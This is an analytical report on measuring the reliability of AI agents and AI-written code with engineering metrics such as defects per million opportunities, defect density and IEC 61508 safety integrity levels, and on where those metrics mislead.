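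To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Seeing their own past errors made the models, including larger ones, more likely to err again. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. The strongest of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps in a single run. If half the attempts fail at that length, the error rate is about 330 per million steps, or 4.9 sigma, for the task of looking up and adding numbers.

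The pattern is even stronger in real tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

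Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error making the next more likely, but some of the effect could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose 5% of runs are on hard tasks, where the agent gets half its steps wrong, the other 95% are on easy tasks, where it gets 2% wrong, and no error causes another. Across all runs, the step after a wrong one would still be wrong 29% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the step after a correct one. The running-total experiment does show errors causing further errors, because the researchers inserted the initial errors themselves, but only in models that answer without reasoning first.

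Errors that bunch together spoil fewer tasks than the same number spread at random. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If these errors were spread at random, 25% of 28-step runs would be free of errors, compared with about 43% with the bunching that Rahman and colleagues measured. The DPMO is the same in both cases, so a team can't calculate how many tasks succeed from the DPMO alone.

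Pan and colleagues warn that multiplying reliabilities can also mislead in the other direction when several agents built on the same model work together, because the agents tend to fail on the same occasions. A second agent that checks the first may therefore miss the errors that matter.

### Errors that the agent repairs

Rolled throughput yield counts a unit as a loss if anyone had to rework it, because rework costs a factory time and money. An agent can often rework a step in seconds, and its user may not care. If $e$ is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

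$$(1 - e(1 - r))^n$$

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If it repairs half its errors, it completes 61%. To complete 99%, it would have to repair 99 of every 100 errors.

Measured repair rates are much lower than that. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on the desktop and 32.8% on the web, typically within two or three steps. Most of the models date from 2025, and the later ones did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, made errors in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

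The formula assumes that a repaired error does no harm and an unrepaired one makes the task fail, but neither is quite true. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60% of tasks when they had repaired every recorded error, 18% when they had repaired only some, and 21% when they had repaired none. The 18% is surprisingly low, but that group probably includes more of the difficult tasks, because a run must contain at least two errors to be in it.

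Feedback from the environment seems to matter a great deal to whether an agent recovers from a mistake. Rahman and colleagues counted an agent as recovering only if it solved the task despite its first mistake, which happened in 30.5% of the runs that contained one. In software work the rate was 72%, even though the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, because a failing test or an error message exposed it. In terminal work the agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. A team can therefore raise $r$ without changing the model by giving the agent tests to run after each change.

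### Wrong from step two

An agent's early assumption can make every later step useless. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it was in the right place. It built an entire website in the wrong folder before a command at step 23 reported that there was no repository there. Most of the commands in between worked as the agent intended, so a grader checking each one could reasonably record a single defect or more than twenty.

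This was an extreme example of a common pattern. Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,794 terminal runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. In the 1,184 failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

Error messages or other warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents in successful runs responded to at least one of them 92% of the time, compared with 37% in failed runs. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also report that no response ever fully removed the error, but they studied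 only failures, and runs in which an agent did remove it would mostly have succeeded and so been excluded. A language model did their labelling, and no human checked the results.

### Finding the cause of most failures

Quality engineers sort defects by cause and start with the largest group, since a few causes usually account for most defects. This method, Pareto analysis, works for agents too. Zhao and colleagues give the figures to do it for their failed runs:

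| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures | Failures left out of 100 if a team removes this cause and all those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | 69 |
| Lacking knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% | 45 |
| Ignoring a stated requirement | 14.9% | 30 |
| Choosing a sound plan but executing it badly | 8.8% | 22 |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | 13 |
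| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% | 8 |
| Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% | 4 |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% | 1 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0 |

A team using these figures would start by making the agent check its assumptions, for example by listing the current folder before writing to it. The figures in the last column are too optimistic. Wang and colleagues found a second, unrelated fault that also led to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, so removing the main cause would not have saved all 34.

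For this analysis, the team should count the mistake that started the trouble in each run, rather than every bad step as DPMO does. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, faulty actions such as invalid commands made up 45% of all mistakes, but about two-thirds of those resulted from an earlier mistake. Reasoning mistakes were more often the original cause. A team that went by the raw count would work on the symptoms.

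But that mistake is hard to find. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, and the best found it in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the terminal runs. Expert readers do better but can differ on which mistake to look for. Wang and colleagues could compare their own labels with those of human annotators in 88 runs, and the two agreed on the exact step in only 45% of them. This was partly because Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault, while the annotators looked for the one whose correction would have saved the run.

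### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, describes improving reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9% as a "march of nines." In a guest post on VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." If he is right, taking a demonstration from 90% to 99.9% requires about twice as much work as reaching 90% did. Mungel applies the claim to a ten-step workflow, which needs 99.9% reliability per step to succeed 99% of the time, but he gives no measurements of the effort.

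The closest available data is on the length of tasks that agents can complete. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled about every seven months. If failures accumulate at a constant rate, an agent that can handle tasks ten times as long will fail a tenth as often on tasks of a given length. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so each added nine of reliability would take about 23 months, or about 13 months at the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reported in June 2026. The time per nine would stay constant as long as the doubling time did, which fits Karpathy's claim.

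This is weak support, because METR's measure is based on 50% success and isn't direct evidence about the higher nines. Companies also spent far more on AI each year over this period, so nines that took equal time probably took increasing amounts of work. Google's reliability engineers expect each extra nine to cost more than the last (see the previous section).

The causes in the table above are another reason to expect some nines to take more work than others. Gaining a nine means removing 90% of failures, which would require eliminating six of the nine causes completely. The work needed for the next nine depends on what causes the remaining failures. If they have many unrelated, rare causes, each cause has to be found and fixed separately, and each fix removes very few failures. If most of them share a cause, one fix may be enough.

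### Identical parts and changing tasks

Six Sigma's statistics describe a stable process that repeatedly makes the same part. Ordinary variation stays within known bounds, so a chart of recent measurements can show whether the process has changed. Pan and colleagues list this monitoring among the methods engineers can adapt to AI, but caution that successive results depend on one another, which violates the usual assumption that their order doesn't matter. They add that evidence about a system expires when its model, documents or tools change.

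An agent's tasks also differ from each other, as do the steps within a task. Results also depend on the scaffold, the program around the model. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another. A single defect rate for the agent would average over these differences.

The Towers of Hanoi is a rare exception, because each of its million moves is nearly the same as the last and has one correct answer. Some office work comes fairly close. If an agent reads the same type of invoice thousands of times a day and copies the same ten fields into the same database, an auditor can define the opportunities for defects in advance and check them. DPMO is a sensible measure for such an agent, and a sudden rise in it should trigger an alarm.

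## Do software defect densities give a fair comparison for AI-written code and agent actions?

Defect density is the number of known defects in a program divided by its length in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). A 50,000-line program with 25 known defects has a density of 0.5 per KLOC. Researchers can calculate this for both human-written and AI-written code, but two densities are comparable only if the counts began at the same stage of development, used the same definition of a defect and included the same kinds of lines.

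### What goes into the count

Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (1993) describes an IBM method in which developers check their code by reasoning about it and a separate team runs it for the first time. Projects using the method averaged 3.3 errors per thousand lines of code (KLOC) over all testing. By Linger's figures, ordinary software has 30 to 50 errors per KLOC when its developers begin testing the individual parts. Many projects start counting only later, when they test whole functions, so one that reports five errors per KLOC may have had 25 or more per KLOC since the code first ran.

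Defect density can vary widely depending on which lines and which defects are counted, as one IBM product shows. The COBOL Structuring Facility, a program that tidies up other programs, had 85,000 lines, of which 52,000 were new. Testers made 179 corrections, which is 3.4 per thousand new lines or 2.1 per thousand lines of the whole product. After customers received it, the figure was 0.1.

Defect densities can be hard to compare because people count lines differently. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a short article for safety engineers, reports 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines for code by the software researcher Les Hatton, and 0.22 per thousand source lines for a system by the British company Praxis. The Praxis count includes comments and annotations. If these made up half of the lines, the system would have 0.44 defects per thousand executable lines.

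Many recent figures count warnings from static-analysis tools rather than confirmed bugs. These tools examine code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. Some warnings are false alarms, others concern harmless untidiness, and the tools miss any mistake that their patterns don't cover. The patterns also change. Tim Hudson of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told the company that runs one such tool, Coverity, that after it updated the tool, his team used it to look for mistakes similar to the Heartbleed security flaw elsewhere in the library. An update like that can raise a program's measured defect density with no change to the program.

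### Where the usual benchmarks come from

The most quoted benchmark is one defect per thousand lines of code (KLOC). *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014), a Synopsys press release, calls it the "accepted industry standard" for good software and gives no source. Ladkin traces the same figure to a discussion in early 2004, in which he and three other specialists agreed that good current practice delivered software with less than one defect per KLOC. Their figure is informed opinion about delivered software, whereas Synopsys applied it to warnings from its own tool.

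Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) gives 0.61 warnings per thousand lines for open-source code and 0.76 for commercial code, based on about 500 million and 9.1 billion lines respectively. Synopsys sells the tool that produced these warnings, so it has an interest in the results. The projects' developers were already using the tool to clean up their code, and they fixed nearly 152,000 of its findings in 2014 alone. The densities therefore describe code after cleanup and can't stand for code that nobody has scanned. Whether open-source or commercial code ranks better also depends on the type of defect. Among Java projects with at least one of the most critical kinds of web security flaw, the open-source ones had 8.61 such flaws per 100,000 lines and the commercial ones 0.56.

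The lowest figures come from Praxis, which wrote software for critical uses. Ladkin cites 0.22 defects per KLOC for SHOLIS, a system that advises on landing helicopters on ships, and 0.04 for the Mondex smart card. SHOLIS had 27,000 lines and Mondex 100,000, so these densities correspond to about six and four defects. Chance can strongly affect counts this small, and Mondex's four defects are compatible with a long-run density between 0.01 and 0.10 per KLOC.

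| Defects per KLOC | Which code | What the figure counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50 | Ordinary software entering its first tests (1993) | Errors of all kinds | Linger at IBM, who gives no source |
| 3.3 | Projects using IBM's Cleanroom method (1987–1993) | All errors found in all testing | Linger, from the projects' reports |
| Under 1 | Software delivered with good practice (2004) | Defects remaining at delivery | Four specialists, by agreement |
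| 0.61 and 0.76 | Open-source and commercial code (2014) | Static-analysis warnings | Synopsys, which sells the tool |
| 0.22 and 0.04 | SHOLIS (1997) and Mondex (1999) | Defects per thousand lines, comments included | Praxis, reported by Ladkin |

### Studies of AI-written code

Researchers comparing AI code with human code can be surest which is which if they generate the AI code themselves. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) does this by giving models the description and opening line of each of almost 800,000 human-written functions (blocks of code that each do one job) in Python, Java and C. The AI and human code differed in both the number and kind of defects. Human code had the problems typical of old, much-changed programs, while AI code repeated a few patterns, such as inputs that the function never uses. The paper advises reviewers of AI code to look for missing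 input checks, leftover debugging code and insecure default settings. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples from people and three models, and found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI code.

Developers, however, usually reject some model output, then edit and test the rest before shipping it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied the code that remains after this process. They searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which code each comment referred to. When they checked by hand, 87 of 100 sampled functions and 98 of 100 sampled files were AI-generated. They matched this code with human code written in the same project before the first sign of AI use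 there, choosing code of similar length where possible.

CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, raised 10.04 warnings per KLOC in the AI code and 13.56 in the human code. The densities of high-risk warnings were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52, so the AI code's advantage came almost entirely from less serious warnings. Many of these were about code that has no effect, such as a stored value that the program never reads. Such warnings made up 51% of the human total and 45% of the AI total. Without them, the densities would be roughly 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code, and the gap would shrink from 26% to 16%. The high-risk results also varied by language. AI code did worse in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and better in C++, Java and Python.

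The human figure of 13.56 is 22 times the density that Synopsys reported for open-source code. The tools and settings differed, and the Synopsys projects had been fixing their warnings, so the gap probably doesn't mean that human code got 22 times worse. Comparing the AI code's 10.04 with the "industry standard" of 1 would make AI code look ten times too buggy, but the same comparison would make human code look nearly fourteen times too buggy.

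Comments like these identify people who asked a chatbot for code and said so. Coding agents leave other traces, such as a special account or a line crediting the agent. Projects receive much of the agents' work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents with 2,275 by people, all in popular Python projects. It counted a change as defective if it introduced a bug that somebody later fixed. The agents' changes were no more likely to be defective than the human ones, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

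This is good evidence about code that has passed review. It is weaker evidence about the code agents write, because maintainers had rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests in the wider collection before the comparison began. The rejection rate ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Codex to 62% for Cognition's Devin. Agents also mostly got repetitive, well-defined work, which is easier to do without introducing bugs.

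Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked at commits, the individual saved changes that make up a project's history. They compared how often developers reverted (undid) commits by agents and by people in the same projects:

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted | How often an agent's commit came just before a human bug fix (1 = as often as chance predicts) |
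|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

For the last column, Khosravani and Mockus looked up the previous commit to the same file whenever a person fixed a bug. Agents had written that commit less often than their share of all commits would predict, which counts against the idea that they cause more than their share of bugs. Khosravani and Mockus regard these ratios as their weakest evidence because their archive lacks between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the commit that appears to come just before a fix often isn't the real one. This problem affects the revert rates less, but those rates leave out bad changes that a team fixes without reverting.

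Both research teams also have the problem that AI wrote some of the code they count as human. Searching for commits from Claude Code's own account finds only 3.3% of those that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to Claude Code by combining several methods, and some agents leave almost no trace in commits. Undetected AI code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever is better. Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by taking their human code from before each project's first labelled AI commit.

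Defects can also take time to appear. Mao and colleagues found little difference in later changes to AI and human code after seven days. Over 30 and 90 days, developers changed the AI code more often, kept changing it for longer and were slightly more likely to fix it, though a minority of commits accounted for most of the difference. Khosravani and Mockus report that the share of commits that fix bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The projects may have had more bugs, or the agent may have been fixing old ones. Neither study followed a large program written mainly by agents through years of use, which a comparison with the table of benchmarks would need.

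### Longer programs and more of them

A developer can lower a program's defect density by making the program longer. If a person solves a problem in 100 lines and an agent solves it in 200 lines with the same single defect, the person's code has 10 defects per thousand lines and the agent's has 5.

AI-written code isn't always longer than human code, so defect density can make it look better or worse than it is. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, AI functions were about half as long as the human functions they were meant to match. If an AI function and its human counterpart each had one defect, the AI function would have about twice the density despite doing the same job equally well. In the projects that Mao and colleagues studied, AI and human files were about equally long, but the AI files had more comments, which lower the density if the line count includes them.

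For OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the ranking against human developers depends on whether reverts are counted per commit or per line. Its commits were 34% more likely to be reverted than human ones. They also added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people, although Khosravani and Mockus measured this on only 41 agent and 58 human commits. At those lengths, developers reverted the agent's work about 28% less often per line added. A maintainer who has to deal with reverts will care about the rate per change. Defects per finished feature would be a better measure still, because people ask for features and would rather get them in fewer lines.

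Defect density also doesn't account for how much code a team writes. Suppose the lower density that Mao and colleagues measured for AI code held everywhere. A team that wrote just over 35% more code would have as many warnings as before, and a team that doubled its output would have about 48% more. In four projects that Khosravani and Mockus describe, commits rose from 151 before OpenHands was introduced to 752 afterwards. They present these figures only as description, and four small projects are weak evidence of an agent's usual effect. But a team whose output grew fivefold would have to cut its defect density by 80% to keep the number of new defects the same.

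Faster output can even make the defect density look better. A density counts only defects that somebody has found, so if a team's reviewers can't keep up with its agents, they will find fewer per line. There was no sign of this in the pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared, where agents' changes drew slightly more review comments on average than people's.

### The faults that fail once in 5,000 years

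Even if all these problems were solved and a team knew exactly how many faults a program contained, it still wouldn't know how often the program would fail. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who analysed faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980 and published the results in 1984. According to Zhao, Adams studied nine large products, and about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

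If a fault appears on average once in 5,000 years of running, 1,000 customers who run the same program for five years can expect to see it once between them. It hardly matters to any one customer.

Zhao calculates that a hundred faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years together cause $100 \times 1/5000 = 0.02$ failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years contributes $1/5 = 0.2$. Removing that one fault therefore prevents ten times as many failures as removing the other hundred.

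If these faults were in two separate programs of 100,000 lines each, the program with the hundred rare faults would have a density of 1 per KLOC and fail about once in 50 years. The program with the single five-year fault would have a density of 0.01 per KLOC, lower than any benchmark in the table above, but would fail ten times as often.

Linger cites similar findings that the failure rates of individual errors in large systems differ by some four orders of magnitude, and that fewer than 3% of the errors cause nearly two-thirds of the failures users report. Ladkin cites Adams's finding on the third of faults that cause failures least often, and infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. This doesn't follow, because those faults cause less than a third of failures.

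Repairs can introduce new faults. Linger, citing Adams, says that the worst errors usually came from fixes to other errors. Removing one 5,000-year fault prevents 0.0002 failures a year, so if the repair has more than one chance in a thousand of introducing a five-year fault, it makes the program less reliable on average. An agent that cleared thousands of old warnings overnight would sharply lower the defect density but could make the program less reliable.

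None of the comparisons of AI and human code gives the rate at which the defects cause failures, and the kinds of defect are only a rough guide to it. A stored value that the program never reads may never cause a failure, while a missing check on input will cause one whenever a user types something unexpected, which could be daily or never. To learn the rate, a team has to run the program on inputs drawn from its operational profile and count the failures. Linger claims that this kind of testing is more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as testing that tries to exercise every part of the code, because it tends to expose the most frequent failures first. The claim comes from the IBM centre that promoted the method, but the reasoning is sound.

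### Errors per thousand actions

An agent that issues refunds or books travel may write no code, so a defect density for it needs a different denominator. A tool call, one of the exposure units that Pan and colleagues suggest, looks like the obvious counterpart to a line of code.

The resemblance is superficial, because a faulty line of code counts as one defect however many times it runs, while each action happens only once. An agent's equivalent of a faulty line is a fault in something that persists, such as its instructions, its tool descriptions or the model itself. The agent described earlier, whose booking tool reads day/month dates as month/day, has one such fault. If it books 1,000 trips spread evenly over the year, about 360 get a wrong date without any warning, because the day could also be a month. The tool rejects about 605 more because the day is above 12, and about 33 come out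 right because the day and month are the same number. Correcting one line in the tool description would fix the problem, but depending on what the team counts, the agent has one defect, 360 errors or 965 errors.

An error rate per action is a failure rate, with actions as the exposure, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with a defect density. Rahman and colleagues' measurements of agents repairing software work out to about 48 wrong steps per thousand, which looks 48 times too high beside the benchmark of one defect per thousand lines. But the benchmark describes finished software after people have tested and corrected it, while the agents' figure includes mistakes that they went on to repair. Linger's figure of 30 to 50 errors per thousand lines of untested code would be closer in timing. The agents' figure falls within that range, but the match is not meaningful because a step and a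 line are different things.

Errors per action is somewhat useful as a failure rate, but like defects per opportunity, it improves when an agent takes harmless extra steps. It also gives equal weight to very different actions, such as writing a 500-line file and fixing a spelling mistake. Suppose a refund agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 950 look up records and 50 send money, and two of the refunds go to the wrong customer. Its rate of two errors per thousand actions sounds respectable, but its rate for refunds is 40 per thousand.

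An error rate per action misses failures in which the agent omits a required action. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a subscription and confirm by email. If the agent cancels it but never sends the email, every action it took was correct. A team can catch such omissions only by listing the actions each task requires, which is possible for a fixed procedure but difficult for an open-ended request.

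Evaluating a coding agent requires two kinds of count. A run can fail, for example by breaking the tests, and that belongs in a rate per task. A run can also succeed but leave a fault in the program, which may cause failures for years, and their frequency can be measured only in later use.

For agents that act directly, the most useful error rate covers one kind of consequential action at a time, such as wrong refunds per thousand refunds sent. Those actions are alike enough to count together, and staff can check a sample against customers' records. This rate leaves out refunds the agent should have sent but didn't. Counting those too, as a share of all the times a refund was due, gives a probability of failure per demand, which is how engineers state the requirements for many safety systems.

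## What do safety integrity levels require, and could an AI agent hold one?

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts requirements of this kind into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It is meant for any industry, and process plants and railways use the same four levels in their own standards.

A SIL applies to a safety function, which is an action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. One example is closing a feed valve before a reactor bursts, which involves the pressure sensor, the computer that reacts to its readings and the valve.

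### From a hazard to a probability

Designers should first try to remove a hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn the user. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, gives this order and places safety functions in the second step.

For each remaining hazardous event, engineers estimate how often it would happen without a safety function and decide how often they can tolerate it, a decision the standard leaves to them. The draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), doesn't require a specific SIL for any particular function and provides only a framework and example methods for determining one.

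Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would exceed what the vessel can hold 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the company can tolerate two bursts in 100,000 years. The function that closes the feed valve then needs a PFD, or average probability of failing dangerously when a demand comes, of no more than

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\text{tolerable frequency}}{\text{demand frequency}} = \frac{2 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{per year}}{0.1\ \text{per year}} = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

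This is one failure in 5,000 demands, which falls in the SIL 3 band.

The required SIL depends on what else protects the reactor. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that works 99 times in 100 and fails independently of the shutdown system, only one pressure rise in 1,000 years gets past the valve. The shutdown function is then allowed to fail on one demand in 50, a PFD of $2 \times 10^{-2}$, so SIL 1 is enough.

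The standard uses PFD for functions that rarely act. For functions in frequent or continuous use, such as keeping a train below its speed limit, it uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition sets the threshold between the two at one demand a year.

| SIL | PFD (rare demands) | Dangerous failures | PFH (frequent or continuous use) | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
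| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

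Each band includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the upper limits, taken from the 2010 edition. IEC gives the floors of $10^{-5}$ per demand and $10^{-9}$ per hour. These floors mark what IEC thinks a single, fairly complex system can achieve at present, so nobody can claim a lower figure for one. Rabanser and colleagues are therefore wrong to give SIL 4 as a failure probability below $10^{-5}$, which is the lowest figure in the SIL 4 band.

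### Parts that wear out and code that doesn't

Engineers can calculate a PFD for parts that wear or break. Suppose a relay in the shutdown circuit fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, and nobody notices until the next demand or the next test. If staff test it every $T$ hours, a failure stays hidden for half that time on average, so

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$. That is within the SIL 3 band but more than twice the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ that the reactor needs. Testing every 4,000 hours, or about every five and a half months, brings it down to the target. The sensor and the valve add their own failures, so in practice the relay could use only part of the allowance.

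This works because a test finds the broken relay and a new one replaces it. Software fails only systematically, and IEC accepts that engineers generally can't estimate the probability of such failures. It lets them treat the target as met if they follow all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. Those requirements are based on industry experience and judgement.

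For software, which Part 3 covers, the requirements are mostly techniques. BSI, the British standards body, describes them as "graded against the required systematic capability", meaning that they become stricter as the required capability rises. Systematic capability is a scale from 1 to 4, corresponding to the four SILs, that expresses how much confidence an element's design and development justify. For example, the 2010 edition highly recommends tests that execute every statement of the program from SIL 2 upward and every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4 it adds tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

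A developer would learn almost nothing from running those tests on a language model. Every request goes through nearly the same multiplications, so a handful of requests would execute most of the code, but the mistakes lie in the billions of numbers the code multiplies. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, list code coverage among the software checks that don't carry over to AI.

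The standard therefore gives a safety function a numerical target but doesn't require anyone to show that its software meets it. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity. They argue that the software inherits a share of the target and that showing it meets that share should be routine, though they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes nearly the opposite view. Like Daniels and Tudor, she rejects applying hardware failure-rate methods to software and machine learning, and she adds that these methods don't uncover the design mistakes behind systematic failures.

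Khlaaf's objection is strongest against techniques that involve examining a machine part by part to find how each could break. It is weaker against Ladkin and Littlewood, who count failures over a sample of real demands and don't assume that anything wears out. But she is right that a developer can't work out what to repair from a failure rate alone.

### Why a 90% score is not SIL 1

An agent that passes 90% of its test tasks has a failure share of $10^{-1}$. On the numbers alone, this just misses SIL 1, which requires a function to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The IEC leaves functions weaker than this outside the standard if they are enough on their own to make the risk tolerable.

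A pass rate also counts every failure, while a SIL concerns only dangerous ones, so the agent may do better against a SIL than its pass rate suggests. If it failed 10% of tasks but only one in twenty of those failures were dangerous, it would fail dangerously on 0.5% of tasks, which is in the SIL 2 band for rare demands.

But most agents work all day, so the hourly scale applies. An agent that handled ten safety-related requests an hour would have to fail dangerously on fewer than one in a million to meet SIL 1. If it failed dangerously on 0.5% of them, it would do so about once every 20 hours, which is 5,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

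A better score wouldn't be enough for a SIL either, because the agent's developers would still have to meet the software requirements. An agent also can't hold a SIL by itself. The IEC notes that its requirements can apply to part of a safety function, but that a part doesn't receive a final SIL. At most, an agent could be one element of a function that has a SIL, as the computer is in the reactor's shutdown system.

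### Software with a long service record

IEC 61508 does contain one route that relies on counting failures. An annex to Part 7 gives guidelines for judging software by its operating record when engineers want to reuse it but it wasn't developed to the standard. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, showing with 95% confidence that such software meets the SIL 3 limit takes 3,000 demands without a failure, or 30 million failure-free hours for a function in continuous use. The section on testing explains where these figures come from.

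Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers "put in the numbers" from their operating records and concluded that their software qualified for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the function in question. They reject the client's argument from these logs, even though the logs cover more than three times the hours required.

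The calculation treats the record as a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of failure. An operating system carries information over from one moment to the next, so its hours are not independent trials. Only a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with every input and its timing, could count as a trial, and such runs almost never repeat. The record is also evidence about a new use only if the operational profile is the same, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would show this for an operating system.

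They insist that "the same" means identical, and give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records leave that mode out because it isn't ordinary operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail when it does, even though the inputs otherwise match the old record.

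A program can also depend on things its developers don't know about. The developer of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that the team had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The counting does work for some software. Certain nuclear protection systems return to the same initial state after each use, so one demand has no effect on the next. An agent that starts each task in a fresh session, with no notes from earlier ones, is similar in this respect. An agent that keeps a memory, or works on a database it changed in earlier tasks, is more like the operating system.

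Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, and in practice language models are not. This condition is stricter than is mathematically necessary. If an agent's random choices in one task are independent of those in the next, and the tasks come from a stable mix, the next task still has a fixed chance of failure, so a failure-free record counts as evidence in the same way.

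The remaining conditions are harder for agents to meet. Somebody must detect every failure, but the graders described earlier miss some. The chance of failure must stay constant, but a provider can change the model. Hidden influences are also a problem, because an agent's success may depend on the layout of one website, and the agent's developer may discover this only when the site changes.

The mix of tasks is perhaps the easiest problem to manage, because an operator can sample real use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that collections of test images are almost never representative, but they make an exception for cases such as all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. These can stand in for a random sample of that hospital's X-rays if the images change little from year to year. A company could treat last year's requests to its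 agent in the same way, though they would represent only that company's customers.

In 2016, IEC published a separate specification on software that is "proven in use". For the third edition, it has also revised the annex, with new wording, explanations and examples.

### Accuracy and hazard rates on the railway

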